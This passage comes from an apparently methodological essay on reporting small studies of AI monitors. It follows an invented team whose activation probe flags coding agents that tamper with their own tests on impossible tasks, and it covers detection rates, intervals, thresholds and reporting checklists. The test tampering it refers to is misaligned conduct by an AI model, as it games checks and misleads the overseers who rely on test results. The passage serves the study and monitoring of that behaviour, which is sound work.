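| Exclusions | 8 of 68 transcripts, all before scoring. The agent crashed in five, and the annotators disagreed about three |
| Threshold | The highest score among 30 other safe transcripts, from the same mix of tasks, for a false-alarm budget of 10% |
| Versions tried | One, at a layer chosen in advance |

The threshold-setting data has 30 safe transcripts, just above the minimum of 29 for a 10% budget. Some of the safe examples come from impossible tasks, which guards against the problem in Sinha's first probe. If impossible tasks produced all of the unsafe transcripts and none of the safe ones, a probe could do well by detecting that the task was impossible.

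| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| False alarms, impossible tasks | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| False alarms, ordinary tasks | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| AUC | 712 of 800 pairs | 0.89 | 0.74 to 0.96 |

The rates have Wilson intervals, and the AUC interval uses the Hanley-McNeil approximation on the log-odds scale. The table omits calibration because the team uses the probe's output only as a score. The abstract or conclusion could make the following claims.

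> In a feasibility study, a probe caught 14 of 20 transcripts in which a coding agent tampered with its tests (70%, 95% interval 48% to 85%). It also flagged 2 of 40 transcripts without tampering (5%, interval 1% to 17%). The threshold came from separate data. Both results met the criteria set in advance for running a larger test. The intervals account for chance in which transcripts were selected from tasks like these, but not for other agents, tampering on ordinary tasks or mistakes in the labels. The study did not test whether reviewing the flagged transcripts would prevent harm.

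A probe with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would flag two or fewer of 40 safe transcripts in about 22% of such tests. The result is therefore encouraging, but it isn't enough to show that the probe stays within its 10% false-alarm budget, so the paragraph doesn't include that claim.

The excluded transcripts could also change the probe's detection rate slightly. If all three disputed ones were unsafe and the probe would have missed them, the rate would be 14 of 23, or 61%. That is still high enough to go ahead, and readers can check this only because the report gives the number of disputed cases.

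The same counts help plan the next study. If the detection rate is around 70%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 80 unsafe transcripts, and measuring it to within five takes about 320. Some of these transcripts should contain tampering in ordinary tasks, because the probe has not yet been tested on that.

### Three tempting sentences

| Tempting sentence | Better version |
|---|---|
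| "The probe detects 70% of test tampering." | "The probe caught 14 of 20 cases of tampering on impossible tasks (95% interval 48% to 85%)." |
| "Nearly nine in ten alarms are correct." | "On a test set that was one-third unsafe, 14 of 16 alarms were correct. At a base rate of 1%, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 12%." |
| "With an ECE of 0.12, the probe is well calibrated." | "Sixty examples are too few to show whether the probe's scores are accurate probabilities." |

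The first sentence presents a result from 20 transcripts as a general property of the probe. It also omits that the team provoked all the tampering with impossible tasks. An agent that tampers for some other reason might have quite different activations.

The second holds only at the test set's base rate, which the team chose. Even the 12% is very uncertain. Precision at a 1% base rate would be about 3% if both rates were at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, and about 38% if both were at the favourable ends.

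An ECE of 0.12 sounds small, but it doesn't justify the third claim. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, even a perfectly calibrated monitor would average an ECE of about 0.13 on 60 examples. That figure is only a rough guide, because evenly spread scores average 0.5 and only a third of these transcripts are unsafe.

### The burden of rules and the risk of box-ticking

Exploratory research often depends on changing course quickly, and a researcher with a promising probe may not want to write down criteria for a two-day study. Fixed criteria could also lead a team to drop an idea that needed only a small change.

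Most of the items take one sentence to report, as the design table shows, and a team writing its paper already has the information, such as how many transcripts it excluded and where its threshold came from. A few items take more work. The invented team had to find a second annotator and label 30 extra transcripts to set its threshold. A team that can't label extra transcripts can still report that it chose the threshold on the test data and present its detection rate as a point on the ROC curve.

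The CONSORT extension also allows researchers to change a study partway through. In one of its examples, a trial of early surgery, the researchers noticed after 11 patients that people in the comparison group were getting early surgery too. They changed when they assigned patients to groups, and reported the change and the reason for it. A team can likewise redesign its probe partway through a study if it reports the change and the reason, and tests the new version on transcripts that did not prompt the redesign.

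Box-ticking is a more serious problem, because a checklist can record that a paper mentions something without showing that the information is useful. The STARD-AI form has a column for where each item appears, and one completed copy answers its first items with entries such as "abstract". A team could fill in "reason for sample size" with "chosen for feasibility", and reviewers would still have to read the entry and ask what could be distinguished with 20 examples. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* says that guidelines recommend what to include but don't dictate the order, so authors can put each detail where it helps the reader.

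There is some evidence that guidelines improve reporting. Eldridge and colleagues cite several studies which found that adopting CONSORT led to better reports of randomised trials, and a review of five leading medical journals which found that articles with a diagram of how participants moved through the trial were considerably more thorough. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) write in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them.

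Publishing advice may not be enough to improve reporting. Eldridge, Bond and colleagues (2015) observed in *Improving the reporting of randomised pilot and feasibility studies* that reports of pilot studies remained poor even though several papers had recommended improvements. Other differences may also partly explain the favourable comparisons, since careful authors are more likely to include a diagram and journals that adopt a guideline may have stricter editors. All this evidence comes from medicine, and more complete reports do not necessarily describe better studies.

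A team testing a monitor can publish a file with the score, label and task type of each of the 60 transcripts, plus the 30 scores used to set the threshold. Readers can then calculate any interval or operating point that the report leaves out. This safeguard takes little work and doesn't depend on anyone filling in a reporting form honestly or well. Mishra and colleagues released their probe's predictions and the scores of the monitors they compared it with.
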